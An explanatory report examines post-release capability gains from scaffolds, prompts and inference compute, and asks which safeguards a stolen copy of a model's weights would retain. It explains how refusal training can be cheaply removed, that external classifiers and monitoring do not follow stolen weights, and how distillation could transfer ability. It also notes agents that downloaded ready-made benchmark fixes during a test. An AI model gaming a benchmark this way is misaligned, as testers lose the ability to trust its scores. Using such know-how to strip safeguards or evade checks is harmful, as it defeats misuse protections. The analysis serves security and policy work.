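# Capability gains after an AI model's release, the safeguards added in response, and what a stolen copy receives of each

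## What can change after a model is released, and what a thief takes

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers. The developer sets these numbers by training, and they usually stay fixed after release. People can still learn to do more with the model as users find better ways to prompt it and programmers write better software around it, so a model that failed at a task on release may manage it a year later. The developer can also add or remove protections against misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack.

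Once a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can't control that copy. Whether the copy keeps getting more useful, and which protections it retains, depends on whether each change is stored in the weights, is publicly available knowledge, or runs on the developer's computers.

### The weights and who holds them

A model passes information through layers of simple calculating units, and numbers called weights set how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge. The second, post-training, shapes it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at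 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of all that expense. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed only two other things a thief would need to run a stolen model: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. An engineer could memorise the architecture and leak it, and a thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

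The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of this kind by December 2025. But RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks the information up without changing the weights. Developers release changed weights as separate new versions. A stolen copy is therefore a snapshot of the weights on the day of the theft, and it gets none of the developer's later changes. If a model kept learning while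 in use, the original would start to differ from the stolen copy immediately. According to the same paper, no leading model did this at scale as of January 2026.

Most leading models are hosted, meaning users reach them through the developer's app or programming interface and the weights never leave the developer's machines. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download. A model is also distinct from the system built on it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Someone who stole GPT-5's weights would not get the rest of that system.

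### Getting more out of the same weights

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The easiest method is to improve the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. Another is to use more computation on each task, for instance by having the model produce many answers and keeping the best. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built scaffolds in which the model works step by step, either using a tool or reasoning further at each step. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on selected examples. Unlike the other methods, it changes the weights, so it requires either a copy of them or a developer who sells fine-tuning as a service.

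Anthropic had its model Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, with and without a file for keeping notes. The model played better with the file, though its weights were the same in both cases. The notes helped Fable 5 more than they helped an older Claude model, so how much a tool helps depends on the model using it.

Changes to the product around a model can also make it perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problem was in the product and did not affect the model's weights.

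Effective capability is what a model achieves with the best elicitation available to its user at a given time. A developer and a thief with identical weights can differ in effective capability because one of them has better tools. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. Testers never know its exact size because they can only try the methods they have. For this reason, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that any measurement of a dangerous ability is a lower bound on what the model could do later.

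The same researchers introduced the term post-training enhancement for any technique that raises performance after the main training run, at small cost compared with that run. They had in mind:

- teaching a model to use tools;
- better prompts;
- scaffolds;
- methods for choosing among many candidate solutions;
- better data for fine-tuning.

The term covers both what a developer does before release and what other people add afterwards. The difference matters for a stolen copy, because the copy already includes anything the developer trained into the weights before the theft.

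Davidson and colleagues compared enhancements that help with different things by converting each into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need *C′* of training computation to reach the same score, the gain is *C′/C*. For example, if a web browser lifts a model to a score that would otherwise take five times the training computation, the gain is 5. The figure applies to the test used and may not carry over to another, since an enhancement such as a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else.

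A developer who expects such gains can keep a safety margin between the capability it measures and the threshold at which it considers the model dangerous. METR cites the possible theft of the weights as one reason for such a margin.

### Protections in the weights and around them

Some safeguards are built in, meaning that the developer trains them into the weights. The most familiar is the habit of refusing certain requests. A thief receives these safeguards with the weights but can train them away. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that safety training sits in the same weights as the model's abilities, with no barrier between the two, so further training can overwrite it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a growing set of studies in which researchers with access to the weights reversed this kind of training cheaply. In *The 2026 Singapore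 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experts cite the relative ease of removing safeguards from published weights as part of the case for international work on the problem.

Some built-in safeguards would probably survive a theft better than others. A model that has been trained to refuse still has the underlying ability, so a thief only needs to get past the refusal. A developer can instead filter the training data, for example by leaving out virology papers, so that the model never learns the ability. The thief would then have to teach it to the model, which takes suitable data and some expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising for open-weight models, but costly at scale and prone to errors.

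External safeguards are separate from a hosted model's weights. They include monitoring, account bans, limits on who may use the model, and classifiers, which are separate programs that flag dangerous-looking requests or answers. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to selected users as Claude Mythos 5, and the two differ in their safeguards. A thief who copies only the weights gets none of these safeguards. The thief might also steal the classifiers, but would have no reason to use them.

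The most drastic external safeguard is turning off the service, but that doesn't stop a stolen copy from running. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users until the end of the month (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

### Four kinds of change

What can change after release falls into four groups, and they reach a stolen snapshot to very different degrees.

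| What changes | Examples | Does it reach a stolen snapshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Public elicitation know-how | Published prompting methods, free scaffolds, fine-tuning recipes | Yes, if the thief has the skill and computing power to use it |
| The developer's private know-how | Unpublished scaffolds, fine-tuning data, training code | Only through a further theft, a leak or rediscovery |
| External safeguards | Classifiers, monitoring, account bans, restricted access | No |
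| New versions of the weights | An updated model with more ability or firmer refusals | Not without a second theft, though some of the ability may leak across |

A thief can use publicly known methods for improving a model, as anyone can. Enhancements cost little compared with pre-training, so, as Davidson and colleagues stress, a wide range of people can develop them, and many publish their work. A thief may even be better placed than a paying customer to improve the model. When METR tried to improve agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4, it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and it thought that full access to the weights might allow substantially stronger results.

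The developer's private know-how can be stolen separately from the model's weights. RAND lists source code, training data and architecture apart from the weights, each with its own security problem. An outsider who copies the weights file may not get the developer's best scaffold, whereas a dishonest employee may already know how it works. A technique that only one company knows this year may be published the next, and the thief can then use it too.

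New versions of the weights can bring both more ability and better built-in safeguards, and a copy stolen earlier gets neither. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, but nobody can make the holder of a stolen copy install it. A thief may still gain some of the new ability through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. With an ordinary account, the thief could question the newest hosted version and train the stolen copy on its replies. Fable 5 has classifiers that check for distillation attempts.

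### The argument in three claims

The worry about stolen snapshots is that a model's effective capability rises after its release, developers tighten their safeguards in response, and a thief gets the rise in capability without the tighter safeguards.

Experiments that hold a model's weights fixed and vary only the scaffold can show that the scaffold causes a gain in capability, at least on the tasks the researchers chose. Public test scores for one model at different dates better reflect what happens in practice, but the test conditions may have changed along with the tools. Estimates of how much further a model might improve, and the safety margins based on them, are forecasts whose value depends on the measurements behind them.

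The evidence for the claim about developers is the record of what companies changed on models already in use, when, and for what stated reason. It is hard to show that a safeguard was added in response to a capability gain, because a company may tighten a filter after outsiders find a way around it, or because a government asked, even if the model has not become more capable. Companies also loosen safeguards, as Anthropic did when it rewrote the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier after launch to let more harmless requests through.

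The claim about the thief is the hardest to test because there is no confirmed theft to study. Open-weight models are the nearest substitute, since their weights also can't be recalled and their users can run them without external safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because a popular open model has many people building tools for it, while a thief would presumably work in secret with a few colleagues. A developer who plans to publish the weights can also prepare for that, for example by filtering the training data, while one who plans to keep them private may rely more on classifiers. The rest of the evidence is reasoned argument about what a thief would have and what would be missing.

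That argument does not depend equally on all three claims. A stolen copy lacks the developer's external safeguards from the first day, whether or not the developer ever tightened them. Whether the copy becomes more dangerous over time depends on how much effective capability rises and how much of that rise comes from public know-how. If most of it does, the copy will keep improving, but if most comes from the developer's private methods and new versions of the weights, the copy will improve slowly and fall behind the hosted model.

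## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the scaffold

When a researcher runs one model on the same tasks under two scaffolds, any difference in the scores comes from the scaffold or from chance. A model picks its words partly at random, so it solves a somewhat different set of tasks on each run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten runs of one unchanged set-up on a standard programming test, in which scores varied by up to 6 percentage points. Most published comparisons run each scaffold only once, and many of the differences they report are no larger than this variation.

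### GPT-4 in 2024

An early experiment of this kind, from METR in March 2024, used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could read and write a combined total of up to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Scores had stopped rising by that point, so a higher limit would probably have made little difference.

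METR began with its simplest scaffold, which let the model do little more than run commands and Python code. The base version of GPT-4, which had only been pre-trained, solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points). OpenAI's post-training produced the whole gain, which was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

METR then improved the scaffold in stages, first adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally it added a reward model, a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings, which chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score then rose from 30% to 38% (±6 points), but the rise was not statistically significant.

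Someone who steals the finished weights already has the post-training gain from 5% to 30%, so only the smaller, less certain gain is left. A thief with only the base model would have to redo the post-training to get the larger gain, but would probably start above 5%, because METR spent only a day or two looking for prompts that suited the base model.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. It also gave reasons its figures could be too high or too low. It kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had some success with them, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength. On the other hand, few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have put less work into those, leaving outsiders more room to improve them. METR also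 didn't try some obvious methods, such as fine-tuning the model on recordings of people doing the tasks.

A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. METR tried the same model with two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again). Both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest scaffold.

### Coding agents in 2026

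By 2026 the leading companies offered scaffolds as products, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026 METR compared each of these two with another scaffold by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Opus 4.5 ran under Claude Code and under ReAct, a plain loop. GPT-5 ran under Codex and under Triframe, a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

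METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It drew many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated both time horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in roughly 85%. That leans towards Triframe, but one side would usually need to lead in about 97.5% of the samples for the difference to be statistically significant.

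METR tested whether too few tokens had limited the commercial scaffolds. Opus 4.5 was allowed 8 million tokens per task, and its results under Claude Code were still improving near that limit. When METR raised the limit to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. METR's earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from the commercial scaffolds.

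Part of the explanation may be that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. Under Codex, GPT-5 often finished with a short report and an offer of further help, although no user was present. In one run under Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes to the prompts could help moderately. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of the model, might do much better under Codex, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double, which still leaves room for quite a large effect.

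Some published scores for Opus 4.5 suggest the opposite. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. Both findings may be right, since the tests differ and Claude Code is meant for software repair. But without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much of the 9.5-point difference is noise.

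Liu and Han did repeated runs of seven models under three scaffolds: Claude Code, its open-source rival OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They took the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of repairs to real software, and separated the 45 hardest from the other 447. On the hard tasks, running the same scaffold a second time changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching to a different scaffold also changed 13%, while switching to a different model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancelled out, because newly solved tasks offset newly failed ones.

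The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a thief with a free scaffold would lose very little on work like this. Claude Code is made by the model's own developer, so it was the scaffold most likely to have an advantage. Of the 45 hard tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs under Claude Code, 37 under mini-SWE-agent and 38 under OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored about 2 points higher under Claude Code than under each of the others, with a plausible range of 0 to 4.

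The developer may have better scaffolds that it doesn't release. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, reports that developers' own scores for recent Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 points higher than the best scores with open-source scaffolds, and attributes the difference to scaffolding. The scores come from different teams under different conditions, so the gap is approximate.

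*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a larger test with much the same results as Liu and Han's. Three open-weight models attempted 642 tasks under three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another.

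Some exceptions are large. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower under OpenCode than under the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't, which probably explains the gap, since nearly all the attempts that ended this way failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

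The experiment could also have missed modest effects. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had access to the web, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the finished repair from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet. If agents can use the web during a comparison, a scaffold with a better browser could appear to make a model a better programmer.

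### Bigger gaps outside programming

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found larger differences on general office-style work. The test used 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. After publishing predictions, Starace had five models attempt each question three times under each of three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. The second had separate roles for planning, carrying out and checking the work. The third had the model write a complete plan and then follow it from a fresh prompt.

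On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% under ReAct and 84% under the scaffold with a checker, a gap of 28 points. This gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap between the best and worst scaffold is 14 points. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to the scaffold, with a gap of 6 points on the same questions.

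Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions. With the faulty attempts removed, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest of the three gained the most, and Starace rejected the prediction. Perhaps the benefit depends on how hard the task is for the model. Opus needs little help with easy questions, but on hard ones it makes many mistakes that a checker can catch.

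There are several reasons to be cautious about the 28-point gap. The two planning scaffolds shared one set of tools, while ReAct had a browser in place of their search tool and no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both planning scaffolds have advantages of similar size over ReAct for Opus, so the difference in tools could explain much of the gap. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished, and most of the missing ones involved Claude models. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money. With it on, a model like Opus 4.7 can reason at length before it acts, which may serve some of the same purpose as a planner, so the planning scaffolds might have added less.

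Small samples can easily produce gaps of this size. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o handled 15 simulated customer-service requests under four scaffolds. Its success rate ranged from 40.0% to 66.7%, a difference of only four requests.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write the scaffolds. A stronger model, the builder, received a sample of questions with their answers and could write any software to help a weaker model answer the rest. The 3,900 questions came from four benchmarks and tested theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what different people know and believe.

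With scaffolds from the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 0.488 to 0.750 (a gain of 0.262), and Gemini-3.5-flash's rose from 0.761 to 0.871 (a gain of 0.110). Models tended to gain more on benchmarks where they had more room to improve (correlation 0.75). Almost all of Gemini's improvement came from a single benchmark. The scaffold lowered Gemini's accuracy in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's.

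These gains are large, but many of them are weak evidence of what the model can do. Builders often noticed that the questions followed a pattern and wrote ordinary code to answer them. In three scaffolds that scored around 90%, code and fixed rules answered at least 98% of the questions, so the model contributed almost nothing. That approach works on a benchmark written from templates, but it would be much less useful for a task like finding an unknown flaw in software, where nobody has worked answers to start from.

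When GPT-5.4-mini wrote a scaffold for itself, its accuracy rose by 0.17 to 0.22. Scaffolds from stronger builders produced average gains of 0.27 to 0.31. A thief therefore might not need to be good at writing scaffolds, because the stolen model could write its own. The thief could also have a newer hosted model write the scaffold, and the stolen copy would then benefit from progress made after the theft.

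### Prompts that stop helping

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to change, and there is some evidence that elaborate ones have lost their value. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts for getting OpenAI models to solve school maths problems: the bare question, the question with a request to think step by step, and the question with a list of strict rules, such as using only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense.

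The rules seemed to help GPT-4o, which solved 97 of 100 problems with them and 93 with the step-by-step prompt. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 did better with the step-by-step prompt, scoring 96.36%, compared with 94.00% with either the rules or the bare question. In one problem, Ben's phone was "two times older" than a phone aged one year. GPT-5 normally took this to mean two years, as most people would, but with the rules it read the phrase literally, as one year plus twice one year, and got the wrong answer.

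This evidence is thin because the advantage on GPT-4o is only four problems, and Khan tried each problem only once, on one benchmark, with models from one company. The paper also identifies its GPT-5 as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model, so it isn't clear exactly which model Khan tested.

Published scores show a similar pattern for whole scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists SWE-bench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the results range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Newer models may need less help from the scaffold, or the weaker scaffolds may have dropped out of use before these models were released. Starace's results for the harder GAIA questions are a reason not to assume the first explanation.

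If the trend is real, it matters most for models stolen in the future. A stolen copy of an older model doesn't change when newer models come out, so a prompt that suited it at the time of the theft will still suit it.

### More computation for each task

Some experiments also keep the scaffold fixed and vary only how much compute the model may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the most extensive work of this kind. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks under one plain ReAct scaffold. They allowed far more tokens than most testers do and let the models submit an answer, think again and submit another. When a run outgrew the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

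The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget beyond the highest level that testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
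| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains have wide margins of error, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains have different explanations. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved results, so the models had probably reached their limit under this scaffold. On the two programming benchmarks, testers already give models large token budgets, and most of the benefit comes at smaller ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these two by about 25%.

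The scoring was generous in counting a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one would get less out of the extra attempts. This is less of a problem for a hacker, who can tell whether an attack on a computer got in.

Hacking is also the area where larger token budgets have helped most consistently. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, covers runs of up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

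The effect looks even larger when expressed as a time horizon. AISI estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the best models could complete at least 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert around 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

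Extra spending helps more with some kinds of security work than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses completed runs to work out how each would have fared with a lower spending limit. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but more expensive runs did not reliably do better on BOTS v1, which tests how well a defender investigates an attack.

Studies disagree about how far the gains continue. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models' success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every period it covers. It also finds that models trained with more computation score higher at any inference budget. A thief with an old model could therefore get further by using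 more computation on each task, but probably couldn't catch up with a much better model that way. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models usually make better use of a large inference budget than older ones.

Unlike the other ways of improving a model, adding computation takes very little know-how. A thief needs the hardware, a simple loop and some method of shortening long runs. As AISI notes, the price of a token keeps falling, which makes larger token budgets affordable. Falling prices alone could make a stolen copy more useful over the years, even if nobody invented a better scaffold.

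### Why the results disagree

The gap between two scaffolds' scores depends as much on the worse scaffold as on the better one. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a proper one. That difference does not mean the model became almost four times as capable. METR's null result in 2026 came from a comparison with scaffolds that already worked well, whereas most of the large gaps come from comparisons in which one side was handicapped in some way.

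The effect of a scaffold also depends on the type of task. In programming, a model with only a command line can run its code, see it fail and try again, so it gets much of what an elaborate scaffold would provide. A question about what somebody in a story believes offers no such feedback. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The figure was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce the results of scientific papers, and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they operate websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577.

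A scaffold that tidies up the model's working notes helps a lot when the token limit is low. Liu and Han mention an experiment in which such a tool nearly doubled the score of a small model that could take in only 20,000 tokens at a time. The same tool may add nothing when the limit is high.

The best scaffold can also differ from model to model. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. The effect can be much stronger if a developer trains a model inside one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. A thief could have this problem if the developer had trained the stolen model to work with private software. Opus 5.5 showed no sign of it, since it did as well on the hardest tasks with a bare command line as with Claude Code.

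### A gap is not yet a gain

None of the gaps between scaffolds described above measures improvement since a model's release. Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher on hard GAIA questions with a planner and a checker than with a plain loop, but both kinds of scaffold predate Opus 4.7, so a user who chose the better one could have had the higher score on release day. Measuring a gain over time would require running the same weights with scaffolds from two different dates.

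A few experiments come close to this. METR's four scaffolds of 2024 roughly followed its own progress over the previous year, and the score rose from 30% with the first to 38% with the last, though that gain is uncertain. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks with a year-old release of Claude Code, and the result was within one task of that with the current release. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold on a fixed model and found that later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without scoring significantly higher.

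All three experiments suggest that a year or so of routine work on a decent scaffold adds little. But each followed a single team's product, so it would miss a new method invented elsewhere, and two of the three covered only programming. The Claude Code comparison also put an old scaffold on a new model, whereas someone who stole a model would be putting new scaffolds on an old one. A direct test would run a 2024 model with the best scaffolds of 2024 and of 2026, on the same tasks and with the same budget, which none of these experiments did.

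## What public test scores show about the same model over time

Leaderboards are public tables of test scores that keep old results next to new ones. If several teams submit results for the same model over a year or so, the table becomes a rough record of how much better people got at using that model. Nobody controls the conditions, so scores may rise for reasons other than better elicitation. But a leaderboard covers attempts by dozens of teams, while most experiments compare two or three scaffolds.

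### GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench

The clearest dated series of scores is for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023. The test is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems that users reported in real Python projects. For each problem, the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Many teams use SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 of these problems that is cheaper to run.

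The first method for this benchmark, from October 2023, was retrieval, in which a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote a repair in one go without running any code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the Lite tasks this way. In March 2024 a Princeton team released SWE-agent, a scaffold with commands for searching, viewing and editing files that suit a language model better than ordinary programmers' tools do. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported 18.00% for the same model using this scaffold. In June 2024 *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported 28.33% using a scaffold that divided the work among five agents, including one to reproduce the fault, one to locate it and one to check the repair. About seven months after the model's release, its published score had risen from 8 tasks out of 300 to 85.

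Yang and colleagues got about a third of that rise by giving the model only a plain command line and a worked example, with which it solved 11.00% of the tasks. SWE-agent's special commands added another 7 points, and CodeR's division of labour added about 10 more. Higher spending explains some of the early gain, since a task cost 8 to 13 times as much with SWE-agent as with retrieval, but CodeR used only about a fifth more tokens than SWE-agent.

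Chen and colleagues also checked whether differences in the test environment could explain CodeR's lead. They took the repairs each scaffold had produced and scored them all in the same environment. CodeR's score fell to 27.33% and SWE-agent's to 16.67%, so the gap stayed between 10 and 11 points.

*SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports an even lower starting score of 1.74% for GPT-4, although the researchers gave the model the exact files that needed changing. This score doesn't belong in the same series because the paper came out before GPT-4 Turbo and the figure comes from a quarter of the full test.

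The series is also hard to extend past June 2024. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) studied all the Lite entries up to September 2025 and counted eight that used only GPT-4. Their table lists the best of the eight between entries that scored 48.33% and 49%. That would be another large gain, but the table groups all versions of GPT-4 together, so this later entry may have used newer weights.

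### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The gap is even larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that people had checked for quality. Their scaffold gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public entry known to use the same model had solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues call these low and high elicitation.

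They give several reasons for the difference. The best scaffolds usually offer more tools or use more computation on each task. Many also build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing a test and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues don't work out how much each contributed to the 29 points. The breakdown matters because a thief who wanted the model for something other than repairing Python projects could reuse the tools and the extra computation but would have to write new task-specific prompts.

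Other public scaffolds fall in between. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists the model at 46.2% with AutoCodeRover, 50.8% with Agentless and 53.0% with OpenHands.

However, Anthropic gave this name to two models, one released in June 2024 and a retrained one released that October. In Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold, the June version solved 26.9% of the tasks and the October version 33.1%. Anyone who compared a June score with an October one would credit the scaffold with about 6 points that came from new training, a gain that a thief with the June weights would not have received.

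Even two simple tests of the October version gave different scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs its own tests, lists that version at 38.00% in its *SWE-bench Verified* table, about 5 points above Pimpale and colleagues' figure.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much smaller gap between low and high elicitation on the hacking test Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified. Their forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66% on Cybench, compared with 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. They think the Cybench gap is smaller because people had put far less effort into raising scores on that test.

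### Models from 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a series of scores over time for a 2025 model is the set of entries for Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that May. Martinez and Franch found ten entries on SWE-bench Verified that used only this model. The median score was 71%, and the highest was 76.8%, from the software company EPAM in August. Chance can move such a score by several points, so it could account for much of EPAM's lead over the median. The entries also cover only about four months.

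Newer models did well with very little scaffolding. SWE-bench's website reports that in July 2025 mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, reached 65% on Verified. That was slightly above the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well above the 54% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast for simple scaffolds in January 2026. By July 2025, developers seem to have trained their models to do much of what had required elaborate scaffolds in 2024.

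There seems to be no dated series of this kind for a 2026 model. One reason is that SWE-bench's default view of its Verified results now shows every model running in the same agent, mini-SWE-agent. This makes it much easier to compare models fairly, but each model normally gets a single score, so the default view no longer shows what people later manage to do with that model.

### Accuracy and cost on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

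The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests models under more than one scaffold and records what each run costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes an early round of 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. In most of the comparisons, a higher setting for reasoning effort made the agents less accurate. More computation per task therefore doesn't always help, though it helped a great deal in AISI's hacking tests.

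Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed a later set of the leaderboard's results, covering 18 models. Many had run under both a general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and a specialist one for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with roughly two years of progress in models, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. Someone running a stolen copy on limited hardware could use such a saving to make many more attempts.

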